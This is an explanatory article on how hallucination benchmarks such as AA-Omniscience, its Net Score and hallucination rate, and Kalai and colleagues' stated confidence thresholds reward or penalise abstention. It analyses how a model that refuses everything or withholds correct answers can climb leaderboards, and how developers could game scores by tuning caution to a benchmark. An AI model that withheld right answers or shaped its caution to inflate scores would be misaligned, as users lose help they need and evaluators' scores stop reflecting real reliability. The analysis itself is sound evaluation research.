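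Taking points off for abstentions would not avoid the trade-off. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention −0.2. A model that refused everything would score −20 per 100 questions, but the break-even confidence would be 40%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* shows that scores with the same break-even rank models in the same order, so this score would give the same ranking as one that deducts two thirds of a point for a wrong answer and nothing for an abstention.

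#### The case for leaving refusal at zero

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that refuses everything may have deserved fourth place. By that measure, a user who relied on a model that gave 39 right answers and 49 wrong ones would have done better without it. The guide to the score in Jackson and colleagues' paper supports this reading. A model that never answers and a model that answers everything and is right half the time both score zero, which the guide describes as neutral. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the researchers call the penalty harsh and list the high rank of refusal as a limitation.

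The two positions fit together only if a one-point penalty is too high for some users. Jackson and colleagues say the penalty is that size because it matches the reward for a right answer. They also say the index reflects how useful a model is likely to be in practice, which is harder to accept when the same penalty applies across six domains. A programmer who gets the wrong function name will often find out as soon as the code runs, but a patient who gets the wrong dose may not find out in time. Even a half-point penalty could be too high for the programmer's error, while a nine-point penalty could be too low for the patient's.

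Zero is therefore a sensible score for refusal, provided that readers take it to mean "no better or worse than having no model". A model that refuses everything is useless even in fourth place, so its rank does not show that it is among the four most capable.

Harder questions also lower models' scores, except that a model that refuses every question always scores zero. Suppose an evaluator removes the 300 questions that are easiest for the invented model. If it answers all of the remaining 700, it gets 250 right and 450 wrong, and its score at a penalty of one drops from 7 to −29. Refusing everything now beats answering everything, although neither the model nor the harm caused by an error has changed. Answering only when confidence is above 50% still beats both, with a score of 11.

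Jackson and colleagues chose hard questions because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. In the launch results, most models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Those results are for obscure professional questions and may not hold for the questions people usually ask.

### Version 1.1 and where zero ranks now

The top scores on the original questions rose quickly. Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in March 2026, and that by mid-September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Much of Astra's gain over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol came from making fewer errors. Figures in a September review by Artificial Analysis (2026) imply that Astra gave over 40% fewer wrong answers than Sol without losing accuracy. Its score, like that of Liquid AI's model, would have improved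 whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the AA-Omniscience question set and renamed the Omniscience Index the Net Score, keeping the same formula. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the new version, 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also dropped the 600 questions it had published with the first version, which developers could have used in training. The company's broader Intelligence Index uses two other AA-Omniscience measures rather than the Net Score.

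Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most models score lower on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis, on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, attributes to the changed questions, not to any decline in the models. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, scoring 46 on the new set and 43 on the old one. The corrected questions may have helped it, but the totals alone can't show whether they did.

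At the start of November 2026, the leaders on version 1.1 were:

| Model | Net Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 |

These standings predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis covered in mid-November. The two-point gap between the Claude models is weak evidence that one is better, since it could easily come from which 3,000 questions were chosen.

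Refusing every question no longer puts a model near the top, since it would now finish 46 points behind third place. Answering only a few questions doesn't work either. A model that was right on 95% of its attempts would have to answer more than 60% of the questions to beat Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas at launch it could have taken first place by answering just over 5%. The formula is the same, but the best models now answer enough questions correctly, and decline enough of the rest, to score far higher than a model that refuses everything.

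The smallest models can still rank first in their size class by refusing every question. In May 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the highest score in its class with −1, so a model that refused everything would have beaten it. The harder questions in version 1.1 are unlikely to have raised scores for models of that size. Someone using the leaderboard to choose a model for a phone or laptop, where only small ones fit, therefore needs to look at accuracy too.

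Among the leaders, the size of the penalty matters more than the score for refusal. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, which with its Net Score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong. The published rates for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Changing the penalty gives approximately these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
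|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 56 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 57 | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. With the penalty of half a point per wrong answer that Jackson and colleagues proposed, the two models' scores are too close to separate, given rounding. With a penalty of one point, Gemini leads by eight points. A penalty of three points suits a user who wants answers only when they are more than 75% likely to be right, and it puts Gemini ahead by more than 40 points. At that penalty Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the leaderboard, scores about the same as a model that never answers.

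## Hallucination rate, and indices that add it to accuracy

The AA-Omniscience leaderboard also ranks models by hallucination rate, where lower is better. The name suggests the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, but that is the error rate, w. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by only those responses that are not correct:

h = w / (1 − c).

The denominator of the hallucination rate covers wrong answers, abstentions and partial answers. The company describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing. A model that never abstains and gives no partial answers has a hallucination rate of 100%, whether it gets 1% or 99% of the questions right.

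The two rates are easy to confuse. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of total answers because they add up to 142%. The 88% is the share of wrong answers among the 46% of questions that the model failed to get right, so the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

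### Why a right answer can make the rate worse

A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score of 0% on both hallucination rate and error rate. Withholding right answers can also lower the hallucination rate, though it doesn't change the error rate. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong, and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. If it withholds half of its right answers, its error rate stays at 20%, but its hallucination rate falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%. The rate falls because the formula treats every question the model didn't answer correctly as one it couldn't answer correctly, so a withheld right answer counts as an appropriate abstention.

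If the same model instead learned the answers to half the questions it used to decline, its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 67%, even though it would now get 70% of all questions right and still get 20% wrong.

One more answer either adds an error to the numerator or, if it is right, takes an abstention out of the denominator. Both raise the rate, except that a right answer leaves it at zero when the model has made no errors. No level of confidence is therefore high enough for an extra answer to improve the rate. The invented model's results follow from this:

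| Policy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 46.5% | 100% |
| Answer above 30% confidence | 19.5% | 39% |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 7.5% | 13% |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 1.5% | 2% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% |

Under the 90% policy, the formula counts 715 questions as unknown to the model, although it could have answered 250 of them correctly.

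At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, against 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Opus gave more wrong answers than Haiku, but also more than twice as many right ones. If Opus had abstained on 20 of the 36 questions per hundred that it answered correctly, its rate would have dropped to 37%, about halfway to Haiku's.

The hallucination rate works well for comparing models with the same accuracy, because the one with fewer wrong answers has the lower rate. When accuracy differs, readers need both the rate and the accuracy.

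### MiniCPM5-1B in first place

MiniCPM5-1B, the small model that scored −1 by declining most questions, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%.

Artificial Analysis didn't give the model's accuracy when it announced the results. But the model's Net Score and hallucination rate imply, after allowing for rounding, that it got at most about 1% of the 6,000 questions right (60 questions) and 1.5% wrong (90 questions). It therefore attempted no more than about 2.5%, not counting partial answers. On the questions it attempted, it was probably wrong more often than right.

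The Net Score is from May and the hallucination rate is from September. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader between those dates, but the change moved most models by less than a point on the company's Intelligence Index, so these limits should be roughly right.

The ranking misled at least one reader. On the discussion page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user asked why the model was beating much larger ones with almost no hallucinations, called it "SOTA [state-of-the-art] level of truth telling", and offered to add the result to the model's description. The developers replied that the figure wasn't necessarily a mistake, but that a small model can get it by often refusing to answer, and that it has to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy. They had left it out of the description for that reason.

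On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2026, at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* page listed no score for that small model on the current Intelligence Index, so the model may have lost first place only because Artificial Analysis had not tested it on the new questions. A model that refused every question would still have a lower hallucination rate than Argon.

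### Recovering the counts from two published numbers

Leaderboards often publish accuracy, Net Score and hallucination rate without the number of wrong answers. Any two of the three are enough to work it out. With the Net Score written as a fraction, N:

- from accuracy and Net Score, w = c − N;
- from accuracy and hallucination rate, w = h(1 − c);
- from Net Score and hallucination rate, c = (N + h) / (1 + h).

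The last comes from substituting w = h(1 − c) into N = c − w and solving for c. Partial answers don't affect any of the three, because they add nothing to the Net Score and are already in the denominator of the hallucination rate. We can check this against VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, which gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54%, a hallucination rate of 88% and a Net Score of 13. The first two figures imply a Net Score of 13.5.

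Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the version 1.1 questions right and about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate was 0.22 / 0.32, or about 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy was 0.65 / 1.11, or 58.6%, and it got about 4.6% wrong.

Claude leads on accuracy because it attempted about 90% of the questions, while Gemini attempted 63%. Net Score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so right answers would have to make up at least half of the difference in attempts for Claude to match Gemini. They make up only about 35%, so Gemini leads on Net Score. The accuracy gap doesn't prove that Claude knows more. Gemini would have matched Claude's accuracy if it had guessed on the 37% of questions it didn't attempt or answered only in part, and got about a quarter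 of them right.

The same algebra puts an upper limit on the accuracy of Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on Net Score. Its Net Score therefore can't have been above 46, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. That is roughly ten points below Carbon, which has nearly three times its hallucination rate.

### How the Intelligence Index uses the rate

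Artificial Analysis is best known for its Intelligence Index, a single number on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In version 5.0.1, the current one, AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the total. The Artificial Analysis methodology gives 10% to accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate, so a model earns

10c + 5(1 − h)

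index points from the benchmark. A model that refuses every question earns nothing for accuracy and the full five points for not hallucinating. A model that knows half the answers and guesses wrongly on the rest also earns five points, all of them for accuracy.

| Policy | Points for accuracy | Points for not hallucinating | Total | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 5.35 | 0 | 5.35 | 108% |
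| Answer above 30% confidence | 5.05 | 3.03 | 8.08 | 63% |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 4.25 | 4.35 | 8.60 | 50% |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 2.85 | 4.90 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 33% |

The invented model scores highest when it answers only the questions on which it is more than 50% confident, as it did under the Net Score. It scores lowest when it refuses every question, but only 0.35 points lower than when it answers every question. More generally, a model that refuses every question outscores any model whose hallucination rate is more than twice its accuracy, which is possible only when accuracy is below 50%.

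The break-even confidence depends on how the model did on the other questions. Suppose a model answers a further small share d of the questions, each with probability p of being right. It gains 10pd points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate rises by about

d × [(1 − p) + ph] / (1 − c),

where the first term in the brackets comes from the new wrong answers and the second from the new right answers, which shrink the denominator. The model loses five times that amount. The gain is larger than the loss when 10p > 5[(1 − p) + ph] / (1 − c), which simplifies to

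p > 1 / (3 − 2c − h).

A model that has refused every question so far raises its index score by giving an answer that is more than 33% likely to be right. The break-even probability is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 105% for Claude Fable 5.1. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would raise Gemini's score and lower Claude's, even though the user's chance of getting a right answer is the same.

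If the break-even is above 100%, even an answer that is certain to be right lowers the score. This happens whenever h is greater than 2(1 − c), as it is for a model that answers everything and gets more than half right. Claude's figure could be just under 100% before rounding. Even if it isn't, withholding right answers would stop raising the score after about one question in a hundred, and the total gain would be less than a hundredth of an index point.

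A model gains more index points by withholding answers that are only likely to be right. Suppose Claude declined ten more questions per hundred, eight of which it would have answered correctly and two incorrectly. Its Net Score would fall from 46 to 40, but its hallucination rate would drop from 69% to 50%, and it would gain about 0.14 index points. If only five of those ten answers had been right, its Net Score would stay the same and it would gain over 0.6 points. A developer who wanted a higher place on the Intelligence Index would therefore have a reason to make the model withhold more right answers than the avoided errors justify, at least if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good.

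### What a few index points are worth

Refusal earns little or nothing in the other 85% of the index. In coding tests, refusing a task generally scores no higher than failing it, and HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, gives credit only for right answers. A model that refused everything would therefore score very low overall. A developer would gain more by making the model cautious about obscure facts while it still attempts everything else.

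The invented model gains 3.25 points by moving from answering everything to the 50% policy. If it were equally cautious on HLE-Diamond, and its chances of being right there were similar, it would lose correct answers on 11% of the questions. That test is worth ten points, so the model would lose 1.1 points and still come out more than two points ahead. For comparison, Raschka's (2026) gallery of model architectures lists a total index score of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4.

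Gaps between the top models can be smaller than that. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.8 one point above GPT-5.5, 56 to 55, on version 4.1 of the index. That version gave accuracy a weight of 8% and non-hallucination a weight of 4%, so the same change of policy would have raised the invented model's score by 2.6 points.

Small models depend more on the non-hallucination points because they earn few points elsewhere. MiniCPM5-2B scored 15 on version 4.2 in September, according to Artificial Analysis. With 8% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 22%, it earned about 4.7 of its 15 points from AA-Omniscience, and would have earned five by refusing every question. Qwen3.5 9B had twice the accuracy but earned only about 2.5 points from AA-Omniscience because it guessed so often. The two models tied overall, although Qwen's total was an estimate.

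### Other versions and the industry indices

Version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026, weighted the two parts equally, at 6.25% each according to VentureBeat. At that weight, a model that refused every question earned 6.25 points, and a model that answered every question earned less unless it got them all right. A model scored above 6.25 only if its accuracy was higher than its hallucination rate, and none of the three models with the best Net Scores in January met that condition. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash earned about 4.1 points each, and Claude Opus 4.5 earned about 5.3.

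MiniCPM5-1B benefited most visibly. It scored 17.9 on version 4.0, and about 6.2 of those points came from refusing AA-Omniscience questions. Its predecessor, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, scored 12.7, with less than one point from AA-Omniscience because its Net Score there was −85. The difference on that benchmark is at least as large as the gap between the two totals, so what Artificial Analysis called "a 5-point increase in intelligence" came from declining to answer. On the other evaluations taken together, the new model was no better than the old one. If it had guessed as its predecessor did, it would have scored between 12 and 13 and finished behind Qwen3.5 2B, which it beat by 1.6 points.

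Its other results were mixed. LLMBase's *MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning)*, a copy of the Artificial Analysis data, lists a score of 82.5% on a simulated customer-service test. It also lists 0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of computing tasks, and 26.9% on GPQA, a four-option science test on which random guessing would score 25%.

Since version 4.1, accuracy has had twice the weight of non-hallucination. Version 4.2 raised the weight of accuracy from 8% to 10% and that of non-hallucination from 4% to 5%. This made refusal worth five points instead of four but left the break-even formula unchanged.

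Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, the German version of its guide to them, gives these weights as of September 2026:

| Index | Knowledge | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and medical | 30% | 10% |
| Legal | 35% | 10% |
| Finance and accounting | 30% | 5% |
| Strategy and operations | 30% | none |
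| Engineering | 35% | none |
| Economics | 35% | none |

The guide describes the knowledge part as recall in the relevant field, which presumably means accuracy. If so, and if accuracy has r times the weight of non-hallucination, the break-even confidence is 1 / (1 + r(1 − c) − h). For a model that has so far refused everything, it is 25% in healthcare, 22% in law and 14% in finance, compared with 33% in the general index. The healthcare index gives non-hallucination twice the weight that the general index does, but it gives knowledge three times the weight, so a model with the same results gains by guessing at lower confidence about a drug dose than about general knowledge. In engineering, strategy and economics, wrong answers on AA-Omniscience carry no penalty, so a model gains by guessing however unsure it is.

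## Prompts that state the confidence threshold

Most benchmarks don't include their scoring rules in the prompt. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A model that is 60% sure of an answer would gain points on average by answering under a one-point penalty, but lose points under a three-point penalty, and the question doesn't specify which penalty applies.

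In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and explains that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With that penalty, answering and abstaining have the same expected score at confidence t. This is an ordinary net score, and the proposal changes only the prompt.

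Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A threshold of 0% is equivalent to plain accuracy, and the prompt then tells the model to make its best guess, as in an exam. The preprint gives the penalties for the three higher thresholds as 1, 2 and 9 points, but the 2 should be 3, because 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The 2026 paper uses 3. An evaluator who copied the 2 would give the model contradictory instructions. With a two-point penalty, the break-even confidence is 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the prompt tells it to abstain below 75%.

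### Why state the rule

Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers and explain this in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Developers are unlikely to agree on one penalty because the harm from an error varies so much, but they don't have to if the prompt states the threshold. The grading is then objective even if the evaluator picked the threshold at random.

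If the prompt states the rule, the developer also doesn't have to choose one level of caution for every test. The invented model scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% confident if the penalty is one point, and more than 90% confident if the penalty is nine points. When the penalty is hidden, the developer has to pick one threshold and lose points on one of the tests, but a model that sees the penalty in the prompt can switch thresholds and get its best possible score on both.

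Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. In the ordinary sense, a model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it calls 70% likely are right. A behaviourally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and says "I don't know" when it is below, but it doesn't have to give a number. (One sentence in the preprint reverses this, so that the model abstains when its chance is above the target.) An evaluator can check for behavioural calibration by comparing the shares of right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

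They also want evaluators to add confidence thresholds to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. A separate hallucination test can reward caution, but a developer who also wants a high score on the better-known benchmarks still has a reason to make the model guess.

Stating the confidence threshold in the prompt makes gaming easier to identify, because the evaluator no longer has to work out what the makers of the score intended. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, a model that declines to give it follows the instructions at a threshold of 75% and breaks them at 50%.

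### Credit for abstaining

The 2026 paper calls a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric" question. It also changes the scale so that an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, while a right answer still earns 1. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

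With c, w and a as the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the new score is c + ta. Replacing a with 1 − c − w gives

c + ta = t + (1 − t) × [c − (t / (1 − t)) × w].

The expression in square brackets is the net score, so at a fixed threshold the two scales rank models in the same order, as scores with the same break-even confidence always do. They can still give a reader very different impressions, as the invented model's results per hundred questions show:

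| Policy | Net score, t = 50% | With credit, t = 50% | Net score, t = 90% | With credit, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 7 | 53.5 | −365 | 53.5 |
| Answer above 30% confidence | 31 | 65.5 | −125 | 77.5 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 35 | 67.5 | −25 | 87.5 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 27 | 63.5 | 15 | 91.5 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

A model that refuses every question scores 90% at a threshold of 90%, which looks excellent if read as accuracy. The best policy beats it by only 1.5 points, and a model that answered every question correctly would beat it by ten. Comparing scores at different thresholds is even more misleading. The 50% policy's score rises from 67.5 to 87.5 as the threshold rises, while its net score falls from 35 to −25 and its users would be better off without it. An evaluator who uses the credit scale should therefore print the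 score for refusing everything next to each result, or subtract it. The choice of scale can also change the ranking when evaluators average over several thresholds, because the credit scale's factor of 1 − t gives higher thresholds less weight.

### Four leading models told the rule

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the full SimpleQA set, first with no scoring rule and then with stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The paper names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a copy of the notes that accompany its code, lists GPT-5.2. The prompts used the credit version of the rule. A small check using the penalty version suggested similar performance.

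The paper reports accuracy and net score, from which the abstention rate without a rule follows. At a one-point penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, stating the rule raised every model's score:

| Model | Right, no rule | Abstained, no rule | Net score, no rule | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | about 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | about 7% | 5 | 18 |
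| Grok 4 | 49% | about 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | about 33% | 7 | 14 |

Grok 4 gained 20 points per hundred questions when the prompt included a rule stating the confidence threshold. The comparison doesn't show whether the threshold itself made the difference, because the prompt without the rule didn't mention abstaining. Better evidence comes from Kalai and colleagues, who raised the threshold while keeping the wording the same. The models abstained more each time, with one exception.

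The four models still didn't abstain enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they all scored below a model that refuses every question, so each was right on fewer than 75% of its attempts in one test and fewer than 90% in the other. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model may also have had a reasonable idea of its chances but failed to compare them with the threshold, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

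The experiment was mainly meant to test whether stated rules encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination. The researchers tried a simple method in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a stated rule, this lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated rule, the method raised the score at every threshold, including 0%.

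The result at 0% is less impressive than it sounds because the method was different there. The prompt ruled out abstaining, so the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. With a one-point penalty for errors, the method helped even when the prompt contained no scoring information, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 and Grok 4's from 2 to 21. Penalizing errors was therefore enough to make the method worth adopting, but stating the rule let a developer adopt it without losing points on an accuracy test.

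A smaller test shows how well a model can follow the simplest rule, which is never to abstain. Without a rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, overtaking o4-mini, which got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got about six more right. Unless its other answers changed a lot between runs, it guessed right on about 9% of the questions it had first declined, so declining them was sensible at any confidence threshold above about 10%.

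### More abstention without following the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether a model that abstains more is following the stated confidence threshold. To follow the threshold, a model must be free to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that makes abstaining easier can raise the abstention rate without the model meeting the other two conditions.

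Moon, an independent researcher, tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three successive training stages of four open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which asks about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with thresholds from 50% to 99%.

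At a threshold of 75%, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by refusing every question, with net scores between −23 and −108 per hundred questions. The Tulu 3 checkpoints declined only 5% to 6% of the questions, although the models in the study answered only 35% to 61% correctly when Moon made them answer every question. The OLMo 3 checkpoints declined 48% to 70% and still scored below zero.

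Moon then took 500 of the questions and added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, the average abstention rate jumped from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by −0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain 5.5 points less. The abstention rates for the final version of each model, and for two larger models from a supplementary test, were:

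| Model | Rule only, t = 50% | Rule only, t = 90% | With the added line, t = 50% | With the added line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

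With the added line, the model already declines 93% of questions, which leaves little room for a higher threshold to raise the rate. But the rate didn't rise without the line either, when there was plenty of room. In four other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The line raised average abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, it raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Most of that increase also occurs without a threshold, so an evaluator who saw only the 75% result could mistake it for evidence that the models were taking the threshold seriously.

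#### Decisions that no threshold can explain

Suppose a model declines a question when the threshold is 75% but answers it when the threshold is 90%. If it followed the rule both times, it estimated its chance of being right as below 75% the first time and above 90% the second. Unless its estimate changed, at least one of the decisions must be wrong. Moon found that models given only the rule made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and the least consistent checkpoint did so on 40.1%.

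Some reversals may not be failures to follow the rule, because a different threshold in the prompt could change the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and some decisions may be noisy. The size of the problem also depends on how the grader recognises an abstention. Even so, an evaluator can run this check without knowing the model's confidence, so it is useful for models whose internal probabilities are not public.

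With the "I abstain" line, reversals were much rarer, at between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. The flat abstention rate could then be consistent with following the rule, if the model's confidence was below 50% for nearly all its answers. The final OLMo 3 model declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 right answers. If its confidence was below 50% on each question it declined, it was following the instruction, but its confidence was far too low on some of them.

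#### Supplying the probability

To remove doubts about what the models believed, Moon stated in the prompt the probability that an answer was correct. Each prompt showed the model one of its own answers, gave this probability (from 20% to 95%) and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. For instance, if the stated probability was 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

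Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. The score is the fall in cases where the rule calls for a different decision at 90%, minus the fall in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

That is close to ignoring the threshold. However, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own view of the answer as to the probability in the prompt, so Moon hadn't fully removed their beliefs from the decision. The average also rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of showing a real one, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. The models could therefore apply the threshold to some extent in the abstract, but did so much less when shown a real question and answer.

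Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better on real questions, with 0.46 and 0.31, though Moon tested them on only 20 questions. But with the added line, their abstention rates rose by only about three points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%. A model can evidently compare two numbers in a prompt without comparing its own confidence with the threshold.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. Moon recorded the probability the checkpoint assigned to "True". These probabilities are poorly calibrated, so Moon adjusted them using questions with known answers. A program then released the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold.

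This guarantees that the model never answers more questions when the threshold goes up. Whether it also scores better depends on the threshold. The averages for the 12 checkpoints on the same 500 questions were:

| Threshold | Method | Attempt rate | Accuracy given an attempt | Points above refusing everything, with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 2.5 |
| 50% | External threshold | 46% | 71% | 9.2 |
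| 75% | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.8 |
| 75% | External threshold | 17% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 90% | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.5 |
| 90% | External threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.1 |

At the 50% threshold, the external threshold was clearly better for every checkpoint. The gain probably came from answering more questions, because when Moon compared the two methods at the same attempt rate, the external threshold wasn't noticeably better at picking which ones to answer. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. At 90%, the difference was 0.6 points on the scale that gives credit for abstaining, or 6.3 points as a net score, but grading about three replies per checkpoint differently would have erased it.

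Moon had adjusted the probabilities using answers to questions from the same test. The results were weaker when the adjustment was based on one dataset and the models were tested on another. With an adjustment based on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored 7.1 points below the "I abstain" line, which is the score for refusing everything. That gap is about 28 points as a net score. With an adjustment based on PopQA and a test on TriviaQA, the method was too cautious but still beat the line by 10.4 points at a threshold of 50%, with no clear difference at 75%.

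The method also needs enough questions with known answers. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, an adjustment based on 100 such questions left the model's score below what it would get by refusing every question. An adjustment based on 200 raised the score slightly above that level.

A developer could gain leaderboard points without necessarily helping users by adjusting a model's probabilities with questions very similar to the benchmark's. The model's threshold would then suit that benchmark, but someone who asked about less familiar subjects could get far more wrong answers than they would expect from the score. An evaluator can guard against this by testing the same system on a second set of questions without letting the developer readjust it.

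### How far do these results apply to larger models?

Moon's main results come from small open models, and the 12 checkpoints are not fully independent because OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same later training. The tests cover short factual questions and vary the threshold under only one wording, with and without the added line. Moon fixed the main hypotheses before grading the replies but did not register them publicly, and no other group took part in the study.

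There are already signs that larger models behave differently. OLMo 2 32B scored a net 33 at a threshold of 75% under the original wording, well above the score for refusing every question. On questions from SimpleQA Verified, the final versions of Moon's four small models didn't abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested, however, generally abstained more as the threshold rose.

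Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, give a more favourable account of four larger models: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test and measured each model's confidence before letting it abstain. Compared with the alternative explanations they tested, this confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of which questions the model then declined.

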